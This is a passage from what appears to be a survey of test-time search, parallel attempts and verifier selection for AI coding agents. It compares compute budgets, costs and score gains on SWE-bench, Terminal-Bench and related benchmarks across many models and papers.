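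*SPROUT* reports results for Qwen3.8-27B trained on 2,115 tasks, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks for comparison. The first three columns of scores below show results without search, and the last shows what the untrained model solved when it had both search and the test reports.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Untrained | Ordinary training | SPROUT training | Untrained, with search |
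|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 51 | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% | 94.1% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% | 78.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% | 89.9% |

SPROUT training beat ordinary training on all three benchmarks, by 13.9 points on average, and each training step took 2.3 hours instead of 3.8. Part of that lead came from ordinary training making the model worse on two benchmarks, and the lead on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard was only five tasks. Compared with the untrained model, SPROUT added 21.6 points on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench, both more than twice the standard error by Wang's rule. Its 3.5-point gain on DeepSWE amounts to four tasks and could be chance.

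On SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, training gave the agent about two thirds of the gain that search had given the untrained model, but on DeepSWE it gave less than a tenth. Training still has a practical advantage over search at test time, because the user runs only one ordinary attempt and needs neither saved states nor a verifier.

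## Search compared with simpler uses of the same computing budget

If a search uses ten times as many tokens as a plain loop, a fair test would give the loop the same number of tokens. Few experiments on SWE-bench do this. SWE-Search cost 14 times as much as its baseline. SWE-Replay gave both methods ten attempts and led by an average of 1.1 points. In the lookahead experiments, the advantage for the Qwen-based agent fell from 9.6 points with one attempt to 6.5 with ten. Experiments on longer attempts, contest problems, teams of agents and machine-learning competitions provide some of the missing evidence, although most use tasks that are easier to score than a GitHub issue.

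### Matching the budgets

Researchers can match two methods in at least four ways:

- **Attempts.** Both methods produce the same number of finished patches. This ignores what each patch costs, including any calls to a critic.
- **Tokens.** Both methods read and write the same amount of text. This treats all tokens alike, although providers charge much less for text that the model rereads from a cache than for text that it writes.
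- **Dollars.** Both methods cost the user the same. The result depends on the provider's prices and on how much of its input each method can cache.
- **Wall-clock time.** Both methods finish equally quickly. This favours methods whose parts can run at the same time.

Prompt caching alone can determine which method performs better on the same budget. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. The cached price applies only if a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. A plain agent gets this price at nearly every step because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a little text at the end. Suppose the search also uses a judge whose prompts rarely begin the same way, so that half of the search's input is new.

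| Per task | One plain attempt | One search |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.1 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Cached input | 0.9 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Output | 0.02 million tokens | 0.1 million tokens |
| All tokens | 1.02 million | 5.1 million |
| Cost | $0.58 | $6.50 |

The search uses as many tokens as five plain attempts but costs as much as eleven. Suppose it resolves 64% of the tasks, while a verifier choosing among plain attempts resolves 62% with five attempts and 66% with eleven. The search is then two percentage points ahead at equal tokens and two behind at equal cost. If the judge's prompts could use the cache as well as the plain agent's do, the search would cost $2.90, the same as five attempts, and would be ahead on both measures. Plain attempts take less wall-clock time either way, because all eleven can run at once, while each step of a search depends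 on earlier ones.

*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) compares three ways of improving a workflow (a fixed series of model calls) that answers questions about a text. Each method had 20 rounds, but their dollar costs differed. Always revising the latest version scored 89.3 and cost $36.70. AFlow, an existing method that picks an earlier high-scoring version at random, scored 87.9 and cost $26.09. Fang and Wang's own tree search scored 91.0 and cost $15.26.

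With the same number of rounds, the single chain beat AFlow by 1.4 points. For the same money, AFlow could have run about eight more rounds and might have caught up. The tree search was the cheapest of the three because the model's input includes the history of the version it is revising, and that history gets longer as a chain grows. The scores are averages of three runs with standard deviations of 0.9 to 2.3 points, so the differences in cost are clearer than the differences in score.

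### A longer attempt or more attempts

The simplest way to give a plain agent loop more computing is to let it run longer. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to fix GitHub issues, then varied its turn limit on SWE-bench Verified while keeping the context limit at 128,000 tokens. The resolve rate rose to 61.4% as the turn limit increased from 25 to 150, but it began to level off after about 125 turns.

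Some of the early gain probably comes from letting attempts that were going well finish. When Song and colleagues collected training data from two other models, most of the successful attempts took between 20 and 60 turns, so a limit of 25 turns would have stopped many of them. Agents can also run too long. Early in one stage of training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the model kept writing and changing tests. About 24% of those attempts had already fixed the issue.

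Song and colleagues set the budget in turns because the amount of text per turn varies widely between tasks. But later turns use more computation, since the agent rereads a longer history each time. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the agent reads about 36 times as much in a 150-turn attempt as in a 25-turn one. The real increase is smaller because many attempts finish well before the limit.

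Running the same model eight times and selecting one patch raised the score from 61.4% to 70.8%. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 76.2% of the tasks, so selection achieved 64% of the possible gain. However, the SWE-World verifier, which selected the patches, sees the test cases, so a user with an unsolved issue could not expect the full 9.4 points.

*SWE-Master* does not compare longer attempts with repeated attempts at the same computing budget. If rereading the history used most of the computing, an equal-budget comparison might be between one attempt of 150 turns and nine attempts of 50. But once extra turns stop helping, any further computing has to go into new attempts or a different method.

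*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a rule for when an agent should stop and start afresh. The rule tracks the agent's best solution as it spends tokens and finds the point where continuing adds no more than a new session would. On a packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, parallel sessions that each stopped at this point scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. On the usual Elo scale, they would produce the better solution about 82% of the time against the long session and 89% against the short ones. This result comes from a single task, where a scoring program identifies the best solution, so no verifier is needed to choose it.

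### Independent samples on contest problems

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared agents with repeated sampling on 216 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The problems were newer than the models, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each method could spend up to $2 per problem or, in a separate comparison, make up to 50 model calls:

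- **Independent samples.** Each model call produces a complete program, without running any code.
- **One agent.** SWE-agent writes, runs and debugs code in a terminal until it uses up the budget.
- **Three agents.** Three separate SWE-agent runs each get a third of the budget.

Independent samples solved the most problems with every model and at every level of difficulty, both at equal cost and at equal numbers of calls. Their lead narrowed only slightly as the budget grew. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the agents' failures, the most common fault was an algorithm that was too slow. In other cases, the agent kept adjusting a failed approach. A fresh sample may start with a different idea.

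Dong and Shigida also derive a measure for comparing methods that a user can run repeatedly. If one run succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, the chance that k independent runs all fail is (1−p)^k. The logarithm of that chance falls by the same amount with each run, so the best use of a large budget is to repeat the method with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose a single call costs 4 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs 20 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. Dividing −ln(1 − success rate) by the cost in dollars gives 0.357/0.04, or 8.9, for the call and 0.916/0.20, or 4.6, for the agent. Five calls cost the same as one agent run, and if the calls are independent, at least one would succeed 83% of the time.

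A longer attempt raises both the chance of success, p, and the cost, c. By the same measure, the best time to stop an attempt and start again is when the ratio of p to c is highest. On one of the easier problems, the agent's cost grew almost as the square of the number of calls, even with caching, so its chance of success would have to grow very quickly to justify a longer attempt.

The experiment favours independent samples because it measures coverage, counting a problem as solved if any submission passes the official judge. With 50 calls, independent sampling gets 50 submissions, while the single agent submits only its finished program. A programmer without the judge would need a verifier to choose one of the 50, and the advantage of independent sampling could then shrink or disappear.

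There are also good reasons to doubt that the result applies to repositories. A contest problem fits on a page and contains everything needed to solve it. A repository is usually far too large for one prompt, so a model that answers in one call needs another program to choose which files it sees, as Claude 2 did, with little success, in the first SWE-bench tests. A useful sample in a repository is usually a whole agent attempt, and each attempt must search for the faulty code again. Dong and Shigida exclude software engineering from their conclusion. Their formula could still help a user decide how long each attempt should be, but only if the user can recognise a correct patch.

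The formula also describes one problem at a time. Because p differs so much between the tasks in a benchmark, a method that makes the best use of the computing budget on one task may use it poorly on another.

### Teams that share their results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested whether the same number of agents do better when they can learn from each other than when they work independently. The tests covered 12 long tasks, from formal proofs to code for graphics processors (GPUs), and each agent usually had 12 hours. All the tasks have a numerical score, and on most of them the agent can check its score as it works.

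The main comparison used 100 agents running Qwen3.8-27B, either all working alone or split into ten teams of ten. Each team had a forum where its members could post notes, scores and complete solution files. The agents had no assigned roles or manager. In both cases, the best solution counted as the result.

| Task | Best of 100 independent agents | Best of ten teams | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carleson Formalization (formal proofs) | 19.0 | 54.8 | 187.7% |
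| KDA Chunk Forward (GPU code) | 11.83 | 16.54 | 39.8% |
| SwinMLP BF16 (GPU code) | 6.29 | 8.33 | 32.5% |
| Borden Source Inversion (groundwater pollution) | 89.3 | 109.0 | 22.1% |
| Graph Node Classification (machine learning) | 81.5 | 95.1 | 17.0% |
| Browser Exploit (security) | 6.00 | 7.00 | 16.7% |
| MoE Load Balance (machine-learning systems) | 0.750 | 0.820 | 9.2% |
| Dabic Gravity Inversion (geophysics) | 33.1 | 34.6 | 4.6% |
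| Multiscale Cantilever (structural design) | 11.50 | 11.70 | 1.7% |
| Ad Placement Optimization (contest problem) | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.7% |
| Active Learning (machine learning) | 0.560 | 0.550 | −1.6% |
| Kimi-Linear Decode (GPU code) | 2.36 | 2.16 | −7.9% |

Teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks, by 27% on average. The proof task accounts for more than half of that average. Without it, the mean gain is 12%, and the median over all 12 tasks is 13%.

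Sharing helps most when agents can build on partial progress. In the proof task, agents fill gaps in a long formal proof, and every finished part remains useful, so one agent can continue from another's work. On KDA Chunk Forward, independent agents got stuck just below a score of 12. The average team scored 13.1, better than the best of the 100 independent agents.

On Ad Placement Optimization, ten independent agents came close to the best score of any method, so teams had little room to improve on them. On Kimi-Linear Decode, almost every attempt scored zero, so the agents had little worth sharing.

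Wang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N samples is

μ + σ × a_N,

where a_N is 1.54 for 10 samples and 2.51 for 100. On Graph Node Classification, one agent had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts 81.7 for the best of 100. One team of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which predicts 92.1 for the best of ten. The actual scores were 81.5 and 95.1. The team's higher mean more than made up for having fewer samples. The model works less well when many attempts fail or scores reach a ceiling, and it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks.

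Ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than a single team of 100 on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried the larger team. Team members often copy a good solution from the forum, sometimes within minutes. This speeds up a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach.

Two further tests separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of extra attempts. On Graph Node Classification, independent agents averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12, so doubling the time added almost nothing. Two agents working as a team for 6 hours averaged 57.4, but the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6. The whole gain at that team size therefore came from having a second attempt. Sharing added much more in teams of ten, where the average was 79.0, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten independent agents.

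The gains were smaller with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With 100 agents, teams clearly beat independent agents on two of eight tasks and led by 2% on a third. On the proof task, independent agents led by about one point.

These comparisons match the number of agents and their working hours but not their token use, and reading a forum takes tokens. The figures for ten teams also come from only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so each depends heavily on one exceptional run. Scoring is again the biggest obstacle for repository work. A team fixing a GitHub issue cannot see how many hidden tests each member's patch passes, so its members might spread a convincing mistake as easily as a correct fix.

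### When every attempt has a score

Machine-learning competitions suit tree search better. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions from the website Kaggle, an agent writes programs that train a model to make predictions. The agent can hold back part of the training data and test each program on it, so every program that runs gets a numerical score. The search does not have to rely on a language model's rating of unfinished work.

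*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) used this setting to separate an agent's search policy, which decides which earlier program to work on next, from its operators, the prompts and procedures that turn that program into a new one. AIDE, the leading agent at the time, used a greedy policy that normally continued from the best-scoring program. Its operators wrote a first draft, fixed errors, made one improvement at a time and summarised past results.

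Toledo and colleagues kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with Monte Carlo tree search or an evolutionary search, which can also combine two programs. They concluded that the operators, not the policy, limited the agent's performance. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes the more advanced policies' benefit in that test as marginal.

They then changed the operators in three ways:

1. The prompt asks for simple programs at first and more complex ones after several attempts from the same starting point.
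2. When the model writes or improves a program, it sees only the other attempts from the same starting point, which encourages it to try something different. When it fixes an error, it sees the earlier attempts to fix it, so it does not undo and repeat the same change.
3. The prompt tells reasoning models to think through the problem before answering.

On 22 of the competitions, the best combination of operators and policy raised the share of runs that earned a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. Changing the policy alone achieved little, but better policies added to the gain once the operators had improved.

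All the agents had 24 hours and one GPU, but the new operators made the model write about twice as many tokens, so some of their advantage may come from extra thinking. The surrounding software also made a large difference. AIDE scored 10.7 points higher in Toledo and colleagues' environment than in the published results, a larger gain than the 8.1 points from the best new agent.

Even with a numerical score, search can fail to choose the best program. The agent scores programs on data it held back, while the competition uses a separate test set. If the agents had chosen their final program by its test score, they would have won medals in another 9% to 13% of runs. That loss is as large as the whole gain from the new operators and policy, and verifiers cause the same kind of loss on SWE-bench.

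Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, reached a similar conclusion with a fixed budget of two hours on 22 processor cores. They ran AIDE and ML-Master, an agent with a policy based on tree search, ten times on each of nine competitions, using GPT-5-mini for both. In ordinary AIDE runs, 46% of the programs hit an error that had already occurred elsewhere in the tree, because AIDE did not pass information between branches.

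Au and colleagues added a shared list of errors and working fixes. If a program in one branch fails because the installed version of a library rejects a certain setting, every later program avoids that setting. The scaffold also abandons a branch if its program times out or produces no output. These changes cut repeated errors to 7.8% and raised the number of gold medals from 22 to 38 for AIDE and from 18 to 29 for ML-Master, out of 90 runs each. Ten of the extra medals for each agent appear to come from a single competition, so the size of the gain on other tasks is less certain.

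They also tested the policy on its own, replacing AIDE's random choice among candidates with Thompson sampling, which favours candidates that have done well but keeps trying those with little evidence. Runs that produced nothing fell from 33 to 15 out of 90, while the best scores hardly changed. Both versions began with 20 drafts instead of the usual five. In the experiment with the shared error list, ordinary AIDE had failed in only 17 of 90 runs, so the new policy may mostly have fixed a problem that the extra drafts caused.

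Au and colleagues suggest that a better policy has little effect because the model often writes almost the same program again. When the branches of a tree are nearly identical, it makes little difference which one the policy chooses. SWE-Search had the same problem, as its agent repeated earlier actions unless it received a critique.

The choice of policy also made little difference on programming problems. With 128 evaluations per problem, Fang and Wang's tree search solved 19.1% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 18.1% for standard Monte Carlo tree search. The full test had 182 problems, so the one-point difference on the hard ones amounts to fewer than two problems.

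In *FML-bench* (2026), which compares six agents on machine-learning research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. The best search policy may depend on how common improvements are. Greedy search tended to do better when many changes could improve the score, while tree search and evolutionary search did better when improvements were rare. An agent that started greedily and explored more widely once it stopped improving beat all six.

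Fixing a GitHub issue looks more like the second case, since most edits bring the agent no closer to passing the hidden tests. That should favour tree search. But the agent in *FML-bench* can use its score to detect when it has stopped improving, whereas an agent working on an issue has only its own tests and a model's judgement.

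## How the gain changes as base models improve

The largest gains so far came from weak agents. Agents that resolve about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified in a plain loop gained up to 21 points from lookahead and selection, while most of those that resolve about three quarters gained less than 2. This doesn't establish that strong models no longer benefit from search, because the experiments also differ in their selectors, in the number of attempts and in how much of the benchmark was left to solve. A gain of 7 points from a starting score of 73% also removes a larger share of the failures than a gain of 18 points from 23%.

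### Anthropic's scores for parallel attempts

Four Claude models released in 2025 have separate scores for single attempts and for several parallel attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, from May 2025, describes the method for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both scores use a simple loop with a command line and a file editor. For the parallel score, Anthropic ran several attempts at each task, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Opus 4 rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic did not state the number of attempts, so it is unknown how much compute these gains required.

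Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, went from 63.7% to 70.3% when Anthropic ranked parallel attempts, according to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on the two models. These figures cover 489 of the 500 tasks, and counting the other 11 as failures would lower them to 62.3% and 68.8%. Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, were 77.2%, and 82.0% "w/ parallel compute", according to *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by Verdent, which makes a coding agent.

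Parallel attempts raised the score by 6.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6.9 for Opus 4, 7.5 for Sonnet 4 and 4.8 for Sonnet 4.5. Only the last gain is noticeably smaller, and it differs from Sonnet 4's by about one standard error. In the same order, parallel attempts removed 18%, 25%, 27% and 21% of the remaining failures. Neither measure declines steadily, though Anthropic may have changed the scoring model or the number of attempts between releases.

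Outsiders can check only the lower scores. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, ran Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 five times each on every task in a plain loop of their own. They got 72.0% and 76.4%, close to Anthropic's lower scores. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* says the higher scores are presented in an arguably misleading way, because users can't use the version that produced them. Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* advertises 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without mentioning parallel attempts.

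Newer models soon passed these scores. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, resolved 80.5% in single attempts when Gupta and colleagues tested it, so six months of model development raised the score about as much as Anthropic's parallel attempts had. Anthropic's later figure for Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9%, is an average over five attempts with no selection among them.

### Nemotron 3.5 Super as its own judge

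NVIDIA still publishes gains from parallel attempts. Its report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, covers two open models. The larger, Super, makes three attempts at each SWE-bench task and five at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE. The same model then picks one of its own attempts, using LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method whose narrow score gaps Sun, Chen and colleagues criticised:

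1. The model reads the task and two attempts, and grades both on one criterion. On Terminal-Bench, the three criteria are whether the attempt meets the stated requirements, whether the terminal output supports success and whether any errors remain.
2. The grades run from A to T. The scaffold takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the 20 letters and computes an average grade between 0 and 1.
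3. It repeats this for every criterion and with the attempts in the opposite order, then averages the six results for each attempt.
4. It turns the two averages, R_i and R_j, into a preference for attempt i:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_i − R_j))).

5. It compares neighbouring attempts in a random ring, takes the two with the highest average preference, and compares each of the others with those two. The attempt with the highest average preference wins.

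If two attempts have average grades of 0.8 and 0.6, the preference for the better one is 55%. With three attempts, the ring already covers every pair, which takes 18 gradings per task.

The table shows the gains. The plain scores for the three SWE-bench sets come from the report's main results and may differ slightly from the averages used to calculate the gains. For Terminal-Bench, the main results list 60.7% instead of 62.7%.

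| Benchmark | Attempts | Plain loop | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 71.1% | 1.1 | 4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 3 | 67.7% | 1.9 | 6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 3 | 51.8% | 2.4 | 5% |
| BrowseComp, 400 questions | 3 | 71.5% | 8.3 | 29% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 62.7% | 9.2 | 25% |
| DeepSWE | 5 | 24.6% | 9.9 | 13% |

The gains are about six tasks each on Verified and Multilingual and about 18 on Pro. None of the three reaches one and a half standard errors by Wang's rule. That rule is probably too strict here, since the selected patches come from the same attempts as the plain average, but the gains are still small. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that using the same model from a different provider could change the single-attempt score by 1.2 points, more than selection added to Nemotron's score on Verified.

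BrowseComp, a test of web research, is the most useful comparison with Verified. The model, the selection method and the number of attempts are the same, and the plain scores are less than half a point apart, yet the gain on BrowseComp is more than seven times as large. A high plain score therefore can't by itself explain a small gain. Either two more attempts seldom solve a GitHub issue that Nemotron failed the first time, or the model is worse at recognising a correct patch than a correct answer. On BrowseComp, selection achieved about 70% of the gain that a perfect choice among the attempts would have given, which means that at least one of the three attempts was correct for about 83% of the questions. The same figure for SWE-bench would show which explanation is right, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives it only for BrowseComp.

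### The experiments side by side

The table below lists the main cases. Rows with the same letter share a benchmark, search method and selector, so they are the fairest to compare. Scores are from SWE-bench Verified unless the row lists another set.

| Group | Method and base model | Year | Plain loop | With search | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SWE-Search, GPT-4o-mini (Lite) | 2024 | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 | 5% |
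| A | SWE-Search, GPT-4o (Lite) | 2024 | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 | 7% |
| – | Lookahead and selection among 5, GPT-4o (50 tasks) | 2025 | 22.0% | 40.0% | 18.0 | 23% |
| – | CodeMonkeys, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 11.6 | 21% |
| B | Rubrics, Qwen3-32B | 2026 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 18.0 | 23% |
| B | Rubrics, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 2026 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 14.6 | 24% |
| C | SWE-TRACE, Qwen3-4B | 2026 | 38.9% | 40.7% | 1.8 | 3% |
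| C | SWE-TRACE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2026 | 63.5% | 71.2% | 7.7 | 21% |
| D | SWE-World verifier (sees hidden tests), SWE-World 32B | 2026 | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 | 29% |
| D | SWE-World verifier (sees hidden tests), SWE-Master 32B | 2026 | 61.4% | 70.8% | 9.4 | 24% |
| – | OpenHands scorer, SWE-World 32B | 2026 | 55.0% | 59.6% | 4.6 | 10% |
| E | SWE-Replay, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 54.4% | 60.2% | 5.8 | 13% |
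| E | SWE-Replay, Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 74.2% | 75.6% | 1.4 | 5% |
| F | SWE-VERIFIER, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 1.7 | 6% |
| F | SWE-VERIFIER, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2026 | 75.5% | 77.2% | 1.7 | 7% |
| – | Parallel attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (489 tasks) | 2025 | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 | 18% |
| G | Parallel attempts, Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 | 25% |
| G | Parallel attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 | 27% |
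| – | Parallel attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 | 21% |
| – | Self-selection, Nemotron 3.5 Super | 2026 | 71.1% | 72.2% | 1.1 | 4% |
| – | Self-selection, Nemotron 3.5 Super (Pro) | 2026 | 51.8% | 54.2% | 2.4 | 5% |
| – | Self-selection, Nemotron 3.5 Super (Multilingual) | 2026 | 67.7% | 69.6% | 1.9 | 6% |

Agents that start with higher scores tend to gain fewer percentage points. No method added more than 7.5 points to an agent that started above 70%, while four of the seven results for agents that started below 50% show gains of more than 11 points. The share of failures removed covers a similar range in both groups, from 3% to 24% for agents that started below 50% and from 4% to 27% for those that started above 70%.

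Groups F and G each contain two models with nearly equal starting scores, so only the other five groups can show a trend, and their results are mixed. In SWE-Search and SWE-TRACE, the stronger model gained more points and removed a larger share of failures. With rubrics, the stronger model gained 3.4 fewer points but removed the same share of failures. With SWE-World's verifier and with SWE-Replay, the stronger model gained fewer points and removed a smaller share of failures.

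The two declines are weak evidence. SWE-World's verifier added 3.8 fewer points to the stronger agent than to the weaker one, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. In the SWE-Replay pair, the plain scores come from other groups' experiments, and the two models ran at different temperatures. The two increases also have problems, because SWE-Search's gains differ by only four tasks and SWE-TRACE's rubric may draw on the hidden tests.

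The 13.2-point gain with SWE-World's verifier is the main counterexample to a general decline in gains. The agent started at 55%, well above CodeMonkeys' starting score, but gained more points and removed a larger share of its failures. The gain depended on the verifier having access to the hidden tests. Older scorers without the tests produced about a third of the gain from the same attempts, so they failed to select most of the correct patches available.

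*SPROUT*'s pass@4 scores on DeepSWE are a cleaner test of how the gain depends on the base model, because they cover five models on one benchmark and involve no selector. Going from one attempt to four raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 34.5 points from 37.2%, and Kimi K3's by 19.7 points from 72.3%. The extra attempts removed 55% of Qwen3.8-27B's failures and 71% of Kimi K3's. With perfect selection, more attempts still help strong models a great deal, and the gain in points shrinks mainly because fewer failures remain.

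### Less room, and attempts that fail together

On SWE-bench Verified, extra attempts solve far fewer of the remaining tasks than independent attempts at equally hard tasks would. Verdent reports that its agent with Sonnet 4.5 resolved 76.1% of the 500 tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three, so the two extra attempts solved only about a fifth of the remaining tasks. If every task had the same 76.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, three attempts would resolve 98.6%. MiniMax-M2.7 was similar, with 75.5% for one attempt and 82.2% for three.

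Repeated attempts by these models at the same task tend to all succeed or all fail, but this isn't true of strong models in general. Kimi K3 has a similar single-attempt score on DeepSWE, and three more attempts solved 71% of the tasks it failed the first time. Kimi K3's extra attempt explains only a little of the difference, so something about the tasks in Verified must make these models fail them repeatedly.

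Faulty tests are a likely cause. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so an agent that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%. Both models' coverage with three attempts is just below that. If most of the tasks they failed on all three attempts were faulty, search could not have solved most of them without cheating.

Newer models have scored above that apparent ceiling. Gupta and colleagues measured 88.8% for Opus 4.8 and 96.6% for Opus 5 in single attempts. Opus 5 fails 17 tasks on average, so it must pass at least 65 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. Whether it passes them by guessing or from memory, search can add at most 3.4 points to its score on Verified, which is too little to distinguish most of the methods in the table.

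Some of the apparent shrinkage arises because the newer experiments often make fewer attempts. CodeMonkeys chose among ten patches and the rubric experiments among 16, while the Nemotron and MiniMax experiments chose among three. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt, and the curve fitted to Brown and colleagues' results implies that three attempts would have added about 7 points of coverage. Three attempts by MiniMax-M2.7 added 6.7 points. Although the benchmarks differ, a perfect selector among three attempts could have gained about as much from a single-attempt rate of 16% as from one of 75%.

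### Selectors no stronger than the agent

Selection works best when the selector is a stronger model than the agent. In the rubric experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged patches by much weaker Qwen models and closed 63% and 56%, respectively, of the gap between random and perfect selection. When MiniMax-M2.7 judged its own three attempts, it closed 6% of the gap. A model that misreads an issue while fixing it may well repeat the mistake when judging the fix.

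A weak agent can use a stronger model to judge its attempts, but the best available agent can't. The gain could therefore shrink as models improve, even if there are still correct patches among the attempts.

Nemotron's results limit this explanation, because a model judging its own work recovered about 70% of the possible gain on BrowseComp and added 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench attempts may be easier to judge because they often leave visible evidence, such as a program that runs or an error message, whereas a patch for a GitHub issue may pass everything the agent ran and still fail a hidden test for a case the agent never considered. Anthropic's scoring model is also evidence against the idea that selection stops working at this level. It added about 7 points to models that already resolved 73%, although the number of attempts is unknown and may account for much of that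 gain.

### Revising within a single attempt

Search might also add less because newer models already do some of what search does. While reviewing attempts on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic noticed that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating one mistake. Later models can also use more computation before they act. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a mode in which the model reflects for up to 128,000 tokens before answering. Anthropic did not use that mode for Claude 4's SWE-bench scores, so the mode can't explain those models' high plain scores.

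Gupta and colleagues measured one form of revision directly. For each task, they collected the correct patches from 105 attempts (21 models with five runs each), or used the maintainers' fix if no attempt had succeeded. They then rebuilt the agent's code after every edit and computed its distance from the nearest correct patch:

D = 1 − (changed lines of that patch already in the agent's code) / (all its changed lines).

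The distance D is 1 before the agent has made any of the right changes and 0 when it has made them all. If a correct patch changes eight lines and the agent has made four of the changes, D is 0.5. If the next edit undoes two of them, D rises to 0.75. Gupta and colleagues call any edit that increases D backtracking. The backtracking rate is the number of these edits divided by the number of all edits that changed D. The rates below cover only attempts that resolved the task.

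| Model | Plain score on Verified | Backtracking on Verified | Backtracking on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 16.9% | 2.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 77.6% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

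Across all the models tested, backtracking rates ranged from 0.9% to 16.9% on Verified and from 0.3% to 5.9% on Pro, and they had little to do with success. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved almost the same share of Verified, but Gemini backtracked about 11 times as often. Within the Claude family, the recent Opus models backtracked about twice as often as Haiku 4.5, while the GPT-5 models stayed below 2%. The rates did not rise with the scores, which is evidence against the idea that stronger models need less outside search because they backtrack more on their own. Rates were also lower on Pro, where the tasks are longer and an agent has more chances to go wrong.

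The rate captures an agent undoing something that was right, so it misses a good deal of revision. Suppose an agent writes a wrong fix that shares no line with any correct patch, notices the mistake and replaces the fix with a correct one. D stays at 1 during the wrong fix and then falls to 0, so the whole episode counts as progress. D also doesn't change when a model considers an idea in its reasoning and rejects it, or reads one file and moves on to another.

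Two examples from Gupta and colleagues show that a model's revisions to its own patch can hurt or help. On a task from the web framework Django, Gemini 3 Flash matched a known correct patch with its first edit. It then replaced the patch with a more complicated condition, refined that condition three times and failed. A tree search would have kept the first version, but this would have helped only if the selector had preferred that version to the one the model preferred. On a task from the astronomy library astropy, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed the bug, removed the fix to compare the results, and discovered a second bug. Its final patch fixed both.

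Most successful attempts on Verified involve little rewriting. Opus 4.6 wrote its patch in a single edit in 70% of its resolved runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 77%. TreeFlex also rolled back less often as training raised its resolve rate. Stronger agents seem to get the edit right on the first try more often, which leaves fewer mistakes for rollback to fix.

### Small gains and planning inside the model

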